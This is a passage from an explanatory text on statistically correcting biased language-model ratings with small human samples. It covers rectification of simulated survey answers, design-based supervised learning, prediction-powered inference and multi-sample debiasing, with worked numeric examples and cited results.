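Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried rectification on simulated survey respondents. They used three US survey questions about how much people had eaten in the past day, how their standard of living compares with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They simulated the answers with four fairly small models, including GPT-4o mini, and corrected the averages with 100 human answers. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true average, as a percentage of it, averaged over the three questions.

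| How the model simulated people | Model alone | Unweighted correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From demographic profiles | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| From personas based on past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| After fine-tuning on earlier answers to the survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| After fine-tuning on other survey questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a bias of 24 to 86% for simulation alone, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model. It also reports that rectification brought the bias below 5%, which is true of the average bias for three of the four methods.

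Nearly all of the improvement came from the human answers. The average weights on the simulated answers were about 0.15 for the food question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The weighted correction raised the effective number of human answers by 1 to 7% on average, depending on the method, and by 14% in the best case. Averaging the 100 human answers alone would therefore have given almost the same error. Without the weight, the simulated answers lowered the effective number by 32 to 43% on average.

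A gain of 14% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Model raters of confidence should do better, because their ratings correlate more strongly with people's. Gemini-2.5-Flash's correlation of 0.63 with human coders on long texts would allow a gain of up to about 65%, and the 0.40 that Ghafouri and colleagues found for ordinary explanations would allow up to about 19%. Both correlations are with the average of several people's ratings, so the gains would be smaller if only one person rated each answer in the sample.

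The weight also offers imperfect protection, because researchers have to estimate it from the same small human sample. Krsteski and colleagues note that estimating it can do more harm than good when the model's answers are only weakly related to people's.

### Dividing human ratings between training and correction

Fine-tuning on human ratings can also improve the model. But researchers can't simply reuse those ratings to correct the model's ratings, because a model usually makes smaller errors on answers it was trained on. The sample would then understate the model's error on the other answers. Adjusting a prompt until the model matches the human sample causes the same problem.

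Krsteski and colleagues tested different ways of dividing 1,000 human answers to the food question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning. With 200 or fewer answers for fine-tuning, the estimates were off by about 1.2% on average, compared with 3.0% with 600 or more. Using more answers for fine-tuning made the simulated answers more useful, but it only raised the gain in the effective number of human answers from about 0.3% to 1.2%. They therefore advise keeping most of the human answers for correction, but warn that the best split depends on the data and the budget.

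The formula for the effective number suggests why. With a correlation of 0.63 and a very large number of model ratings, using 1,000 human ratings only for correction gives about the same precision as 1,660 human ratings alone. Moving 200 of them to fine-tuning matches that precision only if the correlation rises to 0.72, and moving 600 matches it only if the correlation rises to 0.87. Krsteski and colleagues did not include a split with no fine-tuning in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether using even 20% of the human ratings for fine-tuning was better than using none.

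But rectification doesn't change the simulated answers, so they recommend using all the human data for fine-tuning when researchers need the answers themselves, for instance to ask follow-up questions.

### Relationships instead of averages

Many studies of confidence examine a relationship, such as whether an AI sounds surer when it is right. Model ratings can give a misleading estimate of that relationship even when most of them are accurate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a model that labeled 90% of documents correctly. When they used those labels to estimate a relationship, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time.

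In one test by Gligorić and colleagues, using model labels instead of human ones reversed a relationship. The researchers estimated whether news headlines with words such as "proven" or "expert" are more likely to support the view that global warming is a serious concern. Such headlines were less likely to support it according to the human labels, but more likely according to GPT-4o's. Yet of the three tasks tested, this was the one where GPT-4o's labels agreed best with people's.

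Egami and colleagues' solution, design-based supervised learning, corrects each text's value before the analysis. The researcher first sets the probability that a person will rate each answer. These probabilities can differ, but the researcher must know them and none can be zero. If an AI is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 answers, for example, people could rate 100 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. Each wrong answer then has a probability of 0.1 of being rated, and each right one a probability of about 0.011.

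The next step is to train a small statistical model that predicts the human rating from the language model's rating and other facts about the answer, such as its length. An answer that nobody rated keeps its predicted value. An answer that someone did rate gets

corrected value = prediction + (human rating − prediction) / probability of selection

Suppose the predicted rating for each of ten wrong answers is 70, and a person rates one of them at 60. If each answer had a 0.1 chance of being selected for human rating, the selected answer's corrected value is 70 + (60 − 70)/0.1 = −30. This makes no sense as a rating, but the average of the ten is (9 × 70 − 30)/10 = 60, which is correct if the predictions for the other nine are also 10 points too high. The researcher then uses the corrected values in an ordinary regression. A rater's prior-knowledge bias would no longer distort the result, except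 by chance.

This method also doesn't require reserving some human ratings only for training. Egami and colleagues divided the human-labeled documents into five groups and predicted the labels in each group with a model trained on the other four. Each document's prediction therefore came from a model that had not seen its label, and every label could be used for both training and correction. This is easy with a small statistical model, but fine-tuning a large language model five times would take a lot of computation.

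They tested the method with 100 human labels on several tasks. The language model was right 78% of the time when detecting misinformation, and its labels alone gave an estimate of the share of misinformation that was off by 9 percentage points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. That is about as accurate as using 135 human labels without the model. For detecting toxic text, the model was right only 57% of the time, and its labels alone were off by 35 points. The correction again removed the bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, so adding the model's labels barely improved on the human labels alone.

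### Percentages, faithfulness scores and distributions

The same correction works for a percentage. If a model rates 70% of all answers above 80, but in the human-rated sample it rates 72% above 80 and people rate only 50% that high, the corrected figure is 70 − (72 − 50) = 48%. This would repair the kind of error Lyu and Thompson found in acceptance rates. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos and colleagues repeat this step at many cutoffs to estimate medians and other quantiles. The corrected percentages describe the whole distribution of ratings across texts, although in a small sample they may not fall steadily as the cutoff rises, as they should.

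To correct the average faithfulness score, F = 1 − |D − C|, researchers can calculate F twice for each answer in the human sample, once with the model's rating of decisiveness D and once with people's, and adjust the average F by the average difference. Correcting only the average D would not correct the average F, because the absolute value keeps errors in opposite directions from canceling out.

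This requires several people to rate each answer. If internal confidence is 0.60 and two people rate an answer at 0.45 and 0.75, their average equals the internal confidence and F is 1, but either rating alone gives an F of 0.85. With one rating per answer, disagreement between readers would look like unfaithful wording.

Correcting the distribution of readers' ratings of a single answer is harder because most datasets have few ratings per answer. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, ask the language model the same question many times and train a second model to predict the human response from all its responses, whereas earlier methods mostly used only one.

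In a simulation with eight answers per question, using all eight did no better than using their average when the human response depended only on the average. When the response also depended on how ambiguous the question was, which shows in the spread of the answers, using all eight cut the squared error from 0.148 to 0.077. On two surveys and a set of school test questions, the method reduced the error in predicting individual responses by 24 to 71% compared with the uncorrected model. The paper also reports that the predicted distributions were closer to the human ones.

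Unlike rectification, this method does not guarantee unbiased averages. It may also help less with confidence ratings, because it depends on a model's repeated answers varying in an informative way. GPT-4's ratings of probability words hardly varied even when Belem and colleagues sampled its answers at random.

### Errors that remain

Rectification corrects an average but doesn't change the individual scores. In Krsteski and colleagues' food survey, the true mean intake was 1,766 calories a day, and every method's figures for simulated people were off by at least 815 calories on average. A researcher who wants to flag particular answers as overconfident therefore needs a more accurate rater or human ratings of those answers.

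An overall correction can also make a subgroup's average less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to a fine-tuned model's results, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A single correction across several AIs could likewise make the average for one of them less accurate, so a comparison between AIs needs a separate human sample for each one.

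A random sample may contain few or no answers from a small group. If one AI wrote 1% of the answers, a sample of 200 will include about two of them on average, and there is a 13% chance that it will include none. Researchers can avoid this by sampling more of that AI's answers and correcting for the unequal sampling probabilities, as in design-based supervised learning. But if nobody on the panel of readers is over 60, the ratings won't show how older readers would rate the answers, whichever answers are sampled.

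A correction estimated on one set of texts may also be wrong for another. If only the mix of texts has changed, reweighting the old errors can help. Suppose the model rates short answers 2 points too high and long ones 10 points too high. Its average error is 6 points when half of the answers are long and 8.4 points when 80% are. A researcher who knows the new mix can calculate this from the old human ratings, as long as the errors for short and long answers have stayed the same. But if people have never rated texts of the new kind, such as the steps of a reasoning trace, the researcher has to collect human ratings of a random sample of them.
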